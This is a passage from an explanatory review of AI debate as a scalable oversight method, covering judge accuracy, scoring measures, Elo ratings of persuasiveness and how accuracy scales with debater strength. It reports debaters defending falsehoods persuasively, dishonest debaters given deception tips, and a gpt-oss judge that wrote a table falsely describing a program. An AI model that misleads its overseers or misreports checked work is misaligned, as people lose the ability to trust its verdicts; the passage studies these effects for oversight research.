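| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% |

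The last row is approximate because its consultancy run covered more problems than its debate run. In the first three pairings, debate cut acceptance of wrong solutions by 23 to 28 points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. The Opus judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions after debate, although its overall accuracy was 81 per cent. The other two pairings show no such gain.

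One of the programming problems asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program accepted any total of at least n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the sample inputs, found no fault and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a requested total of 3, found that the subtree sizes added up to 5, and rejected the program.

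By contrast, a gpt-oss-20B judge accepted a proposer's faulty program with 99 per cent confidence, even though the critic had named the input, zero, for which it gave the wrong output. The judge wrote a table falsely stating that the program handled zero as a special case.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge checks the critic's claims for itself. An AI reviewer found signs of such checking in 78–100 per cent of the judges' correct verdicts for the three pairings that improved. For gpt-oss, the figure fell from 67–82 per cent without a critic to 16–31 per cent with one. No person checked the reviewer's labels. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

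### Why this is not strictly adversarial debate

No one in this protocol has to defend a falsehood. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, objected that this was closer to a grading procedure with extra steps than to adversarial debate, and that research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case. The protocol's designers agreed that it is not adversarial, and they plan to train models in both kinds of debate, including one in which proposer and critic both lose reward if they agree on a wrong answer.

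The critic endorsed 10 of the 45 wrong solutions in the Gemini pairing and 24 of the 47 in the Opus pairing, so nobody argued for the truth on those puzzles. The judges accepted almost the same number of wrong solutions, 10 and 22. Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from the judge adopting the verdict of a better-informed critic.

The experiment also contains few attempts to talk a judge out of a right answer. Critics wrongly objected to a correct solution in at most 1.7 per cent of puzzle debates and 3.0 to 10.7 per cent of code debates. Later figures for the three pairings of open-weight models suggest that the judges would have resisted further attempts poorly. Their recall (the share of answers of a given kind that a judge labels correctly) was 78 to 90 per cent when the critic was right and 47 to 56 per cent when the critic was wrong. But critics probably err more often on hard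 questions, so difficulty may explain part of the drop.

### Errors in the answer key

Whether an acceptance counts as an error depends on the answer key. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that after debate judges accepted 90 per cent of the solutions labelled wrong, against 30 per cent when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced the difference to faults in the benchmark, and later found at least one possible fault in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. If the labels had been sound, the result would have been strong evidence against debate.

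One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten entries, but the test was written for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. The result was scored as the judge being deceived by false arguments, even though the judge had read the task correctly.

The preprint excludes mathematics because of a related problem. In pilot debates graded only on the final answer, a critic approved a solution that reached the right number, without checking the step it depended on. Three pairings on competition mathematics were added later, after the answer labels in one of the datasets were corrected.

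### Scoring a judge that tends to agree

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main measure because accuracy can reward a judge for giving the same verdict every time. Macro-F1 and its alternatives all start from four counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Solution is incorrect | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

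F1 for correct solutions combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 for incorrect solutions does the same for rejections. Macro-F1 is the average of the two:

- F1 for correct solutions = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 for incorrect solutions = 2TN ÷ (2TN + FP + FN)
- macro-F1 = ½ × (F1 for correct solutions + F1 for incorrect solutions)

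Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Youden's J puts the same information on a scale where guessing scores zero:

- balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP ÷ (TP + FN) + TN ÷ (TN + FP))
- Youden's J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

J also equals the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts.

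Suppose a judge accepts every solution from a proposer that is right 60.8 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 solutions, TP is 608, FP is 392, and TN and FN are both zero.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 608 ÷ 1,000 | 60.8% |
| Macro-F1 | ½ × (1,216 ÷ 1,608 + 0) | 0.378 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × (1 + 0) | 50% |
| Youden's J | 2 × 0.5 − 1 | 0 |

This judge can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at all, but only the last two measures score it exactly at chance. The paper gives the example as a description of Opus 4.5 judging consultancy, but its published counts show that Opus 4.5 accepted 102 of 119 solutions, or 86 per cent.

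In the real Opus results, the judge accepted 65 per cent of the right solutions and 40 per cent of the wrong ones when it saw only the solution. After hearing the proposer's defence, it accepted 96 per cent of the right ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. The defence made the judge more willing to agree but hardly any better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so balanced accuracy barely moved, from 62.4 to 62.8 per cent. Accuracy still rose from 63 to 70 per cent because most solutions were right.

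The same comparison qualifies the finding that debate helps by exposing wrong solutions. Debate did expose more of them than consultancy for Opus. But compared with seeing the solution alone, reading the critic's opening statement raised the Opus judge's acceptance of right solutions by 33 points and of wrong ones by 9. For the larger Qwen pairing, the opening statement lowered acceptance of wrong solutions by 35 points.

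### The dispute over macro-F1

Michael objected that macro-F1 gives a higher score to a judge whose verdicts are evenly divided, even if that judge is only guessing. Consultancy makes judges agree with the consultant more often, so macro-F1 could make debate look better just because its verdicts are more evenly divided.

Michael is right about the direction of the bias. If half of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts 50 at random, the expected numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives are all 25, and macro-F1 is 0.50. If the judge instead accepts 90 at random, true and false positives rise to 45 each, and true and false negatives fall to 5 each. F1 is then 90 ÷ 140 = 0.64 for correct solutions and 10 ÷ 60 = 0.17 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is about 0.40. Michael's figure for the second judge was 0.18, which makes the penalty look much larger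 than it is. Both judges have an accuracy of 50 per cent and a J of zero.

Earlier studies avoided the problem by splitting assigned roles evenly, which makes accuracy in consultancy equal to balanced accuracy. The authors replied that their proposers were right 55 to 78 per cent of the time, so raw accuracy would favour a judge inclined to agree.

They acknowledged that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge agrees, and estimated how much this mattered for the larger Qwen pairing on code. That judge accepted 79 per cent of solutions after debate and 86 per cent after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in acceptance rates could account for about one point of the 14-point gain.

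The paper also recalculates the differences between debate and consultancy. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, obtained by resampling the questions many times.

| Task and pairing | Change in accuracy, points | Change in balanced accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
| Puzzles, Opus | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
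| Code, larger Qwen pairing | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
| Code, gpt-oss | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Code, smaller Qwen pairing | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |
| Mathematics, larger Qwen pairing | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
| Mathematics, smaller Qwen pairing | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |

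Changes in J are twice those in the last column. Five pairings improve on either measure, so the choice of macro-F1 did not create the advantage over consultancy. For the other three, the interval includes zero, so there is no clear advantage. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the gain in balanced accuracy is nearly twice the gain in accuracy, because almost all of the improvement came on wrong solutions, which are about a quarter of all solutions but count for half of balanced accuracy.

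Every measure still needs a good baseline. On mathematics, gpt-oss had a macro-F1 of 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution. The smaller Qwen pairing scored 0.575 after debate and 0.625 with the solution alone. In both cases the proposer's defence lowered the judge's score, and debate did no more than reverse some or all of that loss.

The measured benefit of debate also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, a simpler prompt reduced debate's macro-F1 gain over consultancy from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the score after consultancy rose while the score after debate hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. The recalculated gain of 14.3 points in balanced accuracy comes from the original prompt, so it probably overstates the benefit too.

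### What balanced accuracy leaves out

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a reason to prefer J when a judge's verdicts will serve to compare models. Let x be the true share of correct solutions and y the share that the judge accepts. Then

y = (share of right solutions accepted) × x + (share of wrong solutions accepted) × (1 − x)

If the proposer's accuracy x rises, its acceptance rate y rises by J times as much. For the Gemini judge, J was about 0.50 after consultancy and 0.78 after debate. Improving a proposer from 60 to 70 per cent correct would therefore raise its acceptance rate by 5 points under consultancy and almost 8 under debate. This assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed, which may not hold if the proposer learns to make mistakes that the judge misses.

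Collot and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change which judge looks better. In one of their cases, 8.3 per cent of the items belong to the class the judges must detect. Judge A finds 76 per cent of those items and correctly clears 85 per cent of the rest. Judge B finds 57 per cent and clears 92 per cent. Judge B scores higher on accuracy and macro-F1, but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. In 100,000 simulated comparisons among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models in 75 per cent of comparisons, against 71 per cent for macro-F1 and 68 per cent for accuracy.

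Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit debate. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is the worse error in training, because it rewards faulty reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In another of Collot and colleagues' cases, 200 of 1,000 items are positive. One judge identifies 50 of them and wrongly accepts 20 of the other 800 items. A second judge identifies 40 and wrongly accepts none. The first judge has slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 61 per cent against 60. If the positive items were correct answers and the rest persuasive falsehoods, someone training a model on the verdicts might well choose the second judge. They would need to see the two error rates separately, because the averages are nearly the same.

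## Elo-style ratings of persuasiveness

Judge accuracy, balanced accuracy and the dishonest win rate all require an answer key, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Khan and colleagues therefore wanted to measure debating skill from the judge's verdicts alone, and chose the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

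Even with an answer key, judge accuracy can mislead people trying to build better debaters. When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest debater its own instructions, with tips on deception, judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater had admitted it was defending the wrong answer.

A measure based on winning penalises a debater that refuses to defend falsehoods. Suppose an ordinary debater playing against itself wins 80 per cent of its honest debates and 20 per cent of its dishonest ones. A second debater argues equally well for the truth but concedes whenever it has to defend a falsehood. Against the first debater, it wins 80 per cent of its honest debates and none of its dishonest ones, or 40 per cent overall, which puts it about 70 Elo points behind.

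### From win rates to ratings

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Measure a win rate.** Two debaters defend opposing answers to a set of questions. A debater's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer.
2. **Swap the answers.** Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters change sides and debate every question again. The average of the two win rates shows who is more persuasive.
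3. **Run a tournament.** Each debater meets several opponents.
4. **Fit the ratings.** A program looks for the set of ratings that best predicts the observed win rates.

Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters, built from four language models. Some used best-of-N, and others used critique-and-refinement, in which a second model criticises a draft and the debater revises it. The researchers ran a Swiss-style tournament because matching every debater with every other would have taken 190 matches. They listed the debaters in order of expected strength and paired neighbours who had not yet met. Each winner got a point, and the researchers re-sorted the list by points before the next round. They stopped after four rounds, one fewer than their rule called for, because the ratings already looked representative and another round was not worth the cost. In each of the 40 matches, the two debaters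 argued 291 questions, once with each assignment of answers.

If the two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, then

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Equal ratings predict a win rate of 50 per cent. A lead of 100 points predicts 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91 per cent. Solving for the gap gives

E1 − E2 = 400 × log₁₀(win rate ÷ (1 − win rate))

Elo gaps calculated from observed win rates rarely add up exactly. In the tournament, three versions of Claude 2.1 debated one another, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The version with two critiques beat the plain version 54.4 per cent of the time, a gap of 31 Elo points. The best-of-4 version beat the one with critiques 58.7 per cent of the time, a gap of 61. Best-of-4 should therefore lead the plain version by 92 points, but it won 59.9 per cent of their direct debates, a gap of only 70.

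No set of ratings matches all the observed win rates exactly, so the fit minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. For these three versions alone, the best ratings are roughly 0, 23 and 77, and each predicted win rate is about one percentage point from the observed one. In the full tournament, the program fits ratings for 20 debaters at once. Those ratings also predict the results of the 150 matches that never took place.

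The fitting method seems to matter little. Khan and colleagues also tried TrueSkill, a different rating system, and got the same rankings. Kenton and colleagues chose the ratings that made the observed results most likely, instead of minimising squared error, because they found it worked better with few games. They had 512 debates among five debaters, about 50 for each pair.

### Separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers

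An overall rating averages a debater's honest and dishonest performances. To separate them, Khan and colleagues gave each debater a correct rating, E^C, for debates in which it defends the correct answer, and an incorrect rating, E^I, for the others. When debater 1 defends the correct answer against debater 2,

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E2^I − E1^C)/400))

The correct-answer advantage is E^C − E^I for the same debater. Unlike the overall rating, it requires an answer key to identify which debater was defending the correct answer.

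In self-play, the honest copy has the rating E^C and the dishonest copy has E^I, and the honest copy's win rate equals judge accuracy. Writing A for the advantage,

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−A/400))

A = 400 × log₁₀(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

In Khan and colleagues' main test, model judges were 76 per cent accurate, which gives odds of 0.76 ÷ 0.24 = 3.17 and an advantage, A, of about 200 Elo points. Human judges were 88 per cent accurate, which gives odds of 7.33 and an advantage of about 346 points. An advantage of zero corresponds to 50 per cent accuracy. The advantage and self-play accuracy express the same quantity on two scales, but the Elo scale stretches differences near 100 per cent.

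The 400 in these formulas is a convention. Kenton and colleagues print the formula with 500, which would turn 76 per cent into 250 points and 88 per cent into 433. A reader who compares advantages across the two papers without adjusting for this will overestimate those in the second paper by a quarter.

The fit can estimate a debater's advantage without any self-play. In an invented example, the judge picks the honest side in 80 per cent of debates when A argues honestly against B, 75 per cent when C argues honestly against B, and 70 per cent when C argues honestly against A. The first two results place honest A 241 points above dishonest B and honest C 191 points above dishonest B. The third places honest C 147 points above dishonest A, so dishonest A is 191 − 147 = 44 points above dishonest B. A's advantage is therefore 241 − 44 = 197 points, which predicts an accuracy of about 76 per cent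 when A debates itself. Running those self-play debates would test the ratings. The method needs at least three debaters, because with two it can estimate only the sum of their advantages.

Both studies found that debaters were generally more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. In Kenton and colleagues' study, all five debaters had this advantage. However, the debates used for their ratings had only one round, in which both sides wrote opening arguments without seeing each other's. Neither debater could rebut the other, so the advantage shows that the correct answer was easier to argue for, but not that falsehoods were easy to expose.

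### What a rating refers to

Only the differences between Elo ratings matter. Adding 100 points to every debater's rating leaves the predicted win rates unchanged, so researchers have to choose a zero point. Khan and colleagues set the plain version of Claude 2.1 to zero. A rating of 141 in their tournament can't be compared with a 141 in another unless the two tournaments share a judge and enough debaters to connect the scales.

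Rating differences also depend on the judge. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same tournament matches. In one match, a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater facing the best-of-32 version of GPT-4-Turbo won 18 per cent of the verdicts from a GPT-4-Turbo judge, 25 per cent from Claude 2.1 and 30 per cent from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Those results alone put the debaters 262, 188 and 144 points apart. All three judges read the same arguments, but the weaker judges were less able to tell good ones from bad ones.

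The order of the debaters also changed, mostly in the middle of the table:

| Debater | Rank with GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Rank with Claude 2.1 as judge | Rank with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 with 8 critiques | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 20 | 20 | 20 |

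The same three debaters took the top three places with every judge, and the same four took the bottom four. According to the paper, best-of-16 Claude probably fell because GPT-4-Turbo had selected its arguments. Arguments chosen to suit one model may appeal less to another.

Ratings from AI judges may not carry over to people. Averaged over the three AI judges, the best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141, a version of Claude 2.1 had 79 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had −60. These ratings place Claude much closer to GPT-4-Turbo than to GPT-3.5-Turbo. But when people were the judges, Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo had very similar results, and both were clearly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and AI models differ in what persuades them. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared people's accuracy on different batches of questions and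 didn't fit ratings to human verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues found that debaters' ratings were further apart on questions where the article was hidden from the judge than on questions where everyone saw the same text. They suggest that a judge that can't see the article depends more on what the debaters tell it. A narrow spread of ratings could therefore mean that the debaters are about equally skilled, or that the judge is mostly ignoring them.

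### Length and family preference

A debater can also gain rating points from habits that have little to do with the quality of its case. Khan and colleagues suspected this when critique-and-refinement raised win rates but also made arguments much longer. They ran a separate tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. Ratings rose with length, and they concluded that the GPT-4-Turbo judge preferred longer arguments even to shorter, more truthful ones.

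To address this, they asked for 100-word arguments and rejected any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. This limits the advantage of length but doesn't remove it, since one argument can still be twice as long as another. Anyone who tests a protocol feature by its effect on ratings should check whether it also changes how much the debaters write.

AI judges may also favour debaters from their own model family. Kenton and colleagues noticed that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general capabilities would suggest, and they speculate that this preference is the cause. But GPT-3.5 might simply be a poor debater. Separating the two explanations would require judges from other families to rate the same debates.

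Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of family preference in the three-judge tournament, which allows this kind of comparison. The Claude judge ranked best-of-16 Claude three places lower than the GPT-4-Turbo judge did. A small preference is still possible, because GPT-4-Turbo's role in selecting arguments pushed the ranks in the other direction.

### When one number is not enough

Elo ratings assume that each debater's skill is a single number. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, at a predictable rate. Debaters may not behave like this. One that makes many quick claims might overwhelm a careful opponent but lose to a specialist in refutation. The specialist might then lose to the careful debater, whose case has little in it to refute.

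Suppose that each of these three wins 70 per cent of its debates against one rival and 30 per cent against the other. The best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50 per cent for every match. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, and the ratings don't show that the outcome depends on which two meet. To detect this, researchers can publish the head-to-head win rates and compare them with the fitted ones.

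In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the assumption holds up fairly well where it can be checked. The three versions of Claude 2.1 described above did not beat one another in a circle, and the direct result of 59.9 per cent was three percentage points below the 62.9 per cent implied by the other two matches. With 582 debates per match, that difference could easily be chance. But a Swiss-style tournament allows few such checks because most pairs never meet.

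Researchers usually estimate how uncertain a rating is by bootstrapping. They draw results at random from the original set, putting each one back after it is drawn, until they have a new set of the same size, in which some results appear several times and others not at all. They refit the ratings to the new set, repeat this many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the refitted values. Khan and colleagues repeated the process 1,000 times and Kenton and colleagues 500 times.

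A debater that wins 60 of 100 debates leads its opponent by 70 Elo points. Redrawing those 100 results with replacement would usually give between 50 and 69 wins, so the interval for the lead runs from about 0 to 140 points. If the same questions appear in many matches, the researchers should redraw whole questions rather than individual debates, because an unusually easy question affects every match it appears in.

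The interval accounts only for chance in which debates were sampled. It does not account for a different judge, or for skill that a single number can't describe. With enough debates, the three debaters who beat one another in a circle would have very narrow intervals around ratings that mispredict every match.

### Turning ratings back into win rates

Elo points mean little to most readers, but they can be converted into expected win rates, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) do in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, and saved copies at several stages of training. They had every copy debate every other, fitted Elo ratings to the results, and reported each copy's expected win rate against an average debater in the group. The rate was 31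 per cent for the model before this training and 67 per cent for the fully trained one.

These two figures can also test the single-number assumption. A win rate of 67 per cent puts the trained model 123 points above average, and 31 per cent puts the earlier one 139 points below. The gap of 262 points predicts that the trained model will beat the earlier one 82 per cent of the time, and the paper reports 82.5 per cent. If that figure comes from direct debates between the two, the ratings fit very well. The fit might be worse for debaters built in different ways, because copies of one model at different stages of training probably differ mainly in skill.

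An expected win rate is easier to interpret than a rating, but it still depends on which debaters are in the pool. If Arnesen and colleagues had added stronger debaters and raised the average rating by 50 points, the trained model's expected win rate would have fallen from 67 to 60 per cent, even if it debated exactly as before.

The study also counts wins differently. The two debaters argue each question twice, once from each side, and whoever receives the higher average confidence from the judge wins the question. Suppose the judge is 90 per cent confident in A's answer when A defends the truth, and 80 per cent confident in B's when B does, leaving 20 per cent for A's. A's average confidence is (90 + 20) ÷ 2 = 55 per cent, so A wins. Under Khan and colleagues' method, each debater would have won one debate, for a win rate of 50 per cent, so the same debates can produce different ratings.

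Changing the judge made little difference to the debaters' order. Their win rates with the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge that supplied their training signal had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under a GPT-4o judge that had not been fine-tuned. For consultants trained to persuade the same GPT-4-Turbo judge, the correlation was only 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters learned more generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants learned what worked on one judge. Both judges came from OpenAI, so the result does not show how the debaters would do with another developer's model or with people as judges.

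### Questions without a known true answer

Researchers can also calculate an overall rating when no answer is known to be true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) fitted ratings to debates about 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Four models debated one another, each arguing both sides, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rating, 111, and Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 13. That gap predicts that o3 would win about 64 per cent of their debates. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had negative ratings.

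The researchers could not split these ratings by correctness, so they split them by belief. Before the debates, they had asked each model every question five times and taken its most common answer as its belief. They dropped questions if rewording them changed any model's answer. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their beliefs than when arguing against them.

The gap between these two ratings measures something different from the correct-answer advantage. In an ordinary debate, exactly one debater defends the correct answer, but two models that disagree about a moral question can both argue for what they believe. In self-play, the gap would predict how often the copy arguing for the model's belief wins, but that win rate doesn't show whether the belief is true.

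The judge's own opinions may also explain part of the gap. When both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku chose the same side of a given question 84.5 per cent of the time on average, whoever was defending it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. If the debaters often shared those beliefs, they would have won more often when defending those beliefs, even if they argued no better.

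In a separate test, the researchers showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its belief and one against. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. The two results do not strictly conflict, because a different model made these assessments and it saw single arguments instead of whole debates. Still, they are a reason to treat a rating as a measure of how often a debater wins, not of argument quality.

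### Persuasive skill can serve either side

Khan and colleagues recommend developing debaters to raise their Elo ratings rather than judge accuracy, partly because a high rating requires a debater to be persuasive on both sides. The rating is therefore useful for building a demanding test, since testing whether a protocol resists persuasive lies requires a debater that can tell them. Because the rating also rewards persuasive lying, a rise in it is not evidence that the judge is finding the truth more often.

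An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Here the second debater is better than the first at defending both kinds of answer, but its improvement is larger for falsehoods:

| | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Correct-answer advantage | Self-play accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First debater | 100 | −100 | 200 | 76% |
| Second debater | 150 | 50 | 100 | 64% |

When the two debaters meet, the second wins 81 per cent of debates when defending the truth and 43 per cent when defending the falsehood. Its overall win rate is 62 per cent, which gives it a lead of about 84 rating points. Replacing the first debater with the second would therefore raise the rating while lowering the judge's accuracy by 12 percentage points. Without an answer key, the researchers would see the higher rating but not the drop in accuracy.

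## Does accuracy rise as debaters grow stronger?

Persuasive skill can serve either side of a debate. To find out which side gains more from it, researchers plot judge accuracy against debater strength and measure the slope of the line:

slope = change in judge accuracy ÷ change in debater strength

Strength usually means an Elo rating or a win rate against other debaters. Accuracy is usually measured in self-play debates, so both sides grow stronger together. The slope is the change in accuracy for a given change in rating, for example 3 percentage points per 100 Elo points.

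Anyone planning to use a protocol with later models needs to know how its accuracy changes as debaters grow stronger. Suppose one protocol gives 80 per cent accuracy today but loses 4 percentage points for every 100 rating points the debaters gain. A second gives 73 per cent today and gains 3 percentage points for the same increase. If both trends stay linear, the protocols are equally accurate once debaters are 100 rating points stronger, and the second is more accurate beyond that.

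### Which skill improves

Take again the invented debater rated 100 for correct answers and −100 for incorrect ones, whose more persuasive replacement lowered the judge's accuracy. The table sets that case, in the last row, beside two others in which the average rating also rises by 100 points:

| | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Correct-answer advantage | Self-play accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
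| Original debater | 100 | −100 | 200 | 76% |
| Both ratings gain 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| Correct gains 150, incorrect gains 50 | 250 | −50 | 300 | 85% |
| Correct gains 50, incorrect gains 150 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 64% |

If the new debater has improved equally at defending the truth and defending falsehood, it beats the original in 60 per cent of their debates, but the judge is no more accurate than before. Accuracy rises only if the debater improves more at defending the truth than at defending falsehood.

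The rules of debate don't guarantee that accuracy will rise as debaters grow stronger. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise.

Accuracy falls if only the dishonest debater improves. When the original debater defends the truth, accuracy is 76 per cent against an opponent with an incorrect rating of −100, 64 per cent at a rating of 0, and 50 per cent at 100. Self-play can't test this case because both sides are copies of one model.

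A better judge can also raise accuracy without any change in the debaters. When Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to three judges, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater strength. If a developer upgrades the judge and the debaters together, accuracy may rise entirely because of the judge. Elasky and colleagues' results have this problem. The three model pairings that benefited from debate were the most capable, but each had a different debater and a different judge, so the results don't show how accuracy changes with debater strength alone.

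### Evidence from prompted debaters

Khan and colleagues rated their 20 debaters in the cross-play tournament, then had each debate a copy of itself on 400 different questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged both the tournament and the self-debates. Accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, and so did the correct-answer advantage. Accuracy also rose with debater strength when the judge was a different model from the one that had selected the debaters' arguments.

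The trend is less clear among the best debaters. Arnesen and colleagues consider its direction ambiguous for models at the level of GPT-4. This ambiguity matters because those models are the closest to future systems.

For consultancy, Khan and colleagues found a negative slope: the more often a consultant persuaded the judge, the less accurate the judge became. Part of this is arithmetic. Let a be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes and b the share of incorrect ones. Then

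consultant's win rate = ½ × (a + b)

judge accuracy = ½ × (a + 1 − b)

When a consultant wins more than half the time, the judge's accuracy can be at most 1.5 minus the consultant's win rate. That is 80 per cent for a win rate of 70 per cent, and 60 per cent for a win rate of 90 per cent. Arnesen and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the strongest of these consultants more than 90 per cent of the time, so its accuracy with them was below 60 per cent. Debate has no such limit, because the two copies in self-play always average a 50 per cent win rate.

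The consultants also improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made them good at defending right answers, so selecting for persuasiveness had more room to improve their defense of wrong ones.

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy in debate rose less steeply with debater strength. With five debaters and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings on tasks where the judge could not see the article. When everyone saw the same text, accuracy differed little between debaters. The correct-answer advantage also grew slightly with rating when the article was hidden, but showed no clear trend otherwise.

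In one comparison in that study, which held the model fixed, choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but did not significantly change judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate training, because this kind of selection, known as best-of-N, is meant to approximate training.

A replication on grade-school mathematics supports the weaker result. The experimenters generated 100 wrong answers with supporting proofs, paired them with the right answers, and had four judges assess single-turn debates by seven models. Judges were no more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In both studies, the judge could already see everything needed to answer the question, so a better debater had no hidden evidence to supply.

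### Wide gaps between debater and judge

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared debaters and judges across a wider range of models. Each of 13 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, judged debates by every model. The debates lasted three rounds and covered 20 questions from each of four datasets.

The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. They then used the debate results to fit two more ratings for each model, one as a judge and one as a debater. A judge wins by picking the correct answer, and the model that supplies both debaters wins when the judge is wrong. The debater rating therefore measures how often a model's debates mislead the judge, which differs from persuasiveness in Khan and colleagues' sense.

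On TruthfulQA, judges with more general ability were right more often, while more capable debaters neither helped nor harmed them. The pattern was similar on the hidden-story questions from QuALITY and on a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, accuracy mostly stayed flat as either judges or debaters grew more capable. Engels and colleagues see the result as promising, because judges may remain effective against very persuasive debaters. But accuracy stayed about level as debaters grew stronger, which on QuALITY conflicts with the rise that Khan and colleagues found. The test had only 20 QuALITY questions and ranked debaters by general ability instead of debating skill, and either could explain the difference.

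The paper also estimates how well debate would work if the debaters' general rating were 400 points above the judge's. Its figure of 51.7 per cent is the estimated chance that every step succeeds in a chain of oversight, where a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. This is different from judge accuracy. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best result. With one step, 51.7 per cent would be barely better than guessing, but with two equally reliable steps, it would mean that each succeeds about 72 per cent of the time.

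The general ratings of the models in the experiment ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of 274 points. The estimate for a 400-point gap therefore depends on the fitted lines staying straight well beyond the data.

### Training debaters to win

Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 progress update from Anthropic described an early attempt to train debaters with reinforcement learning. In single-turn debates about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, judge accuracy did not improve as the trained debaters' ratings rose. Arnesen and colleagues cite the work as a failure to find a positive trend, while Kenton and colleagues' 2024 paper counts it among studies with a stronger effect than their own. These descriptions may differ because the update also covered prompted debaters and a trained judge.

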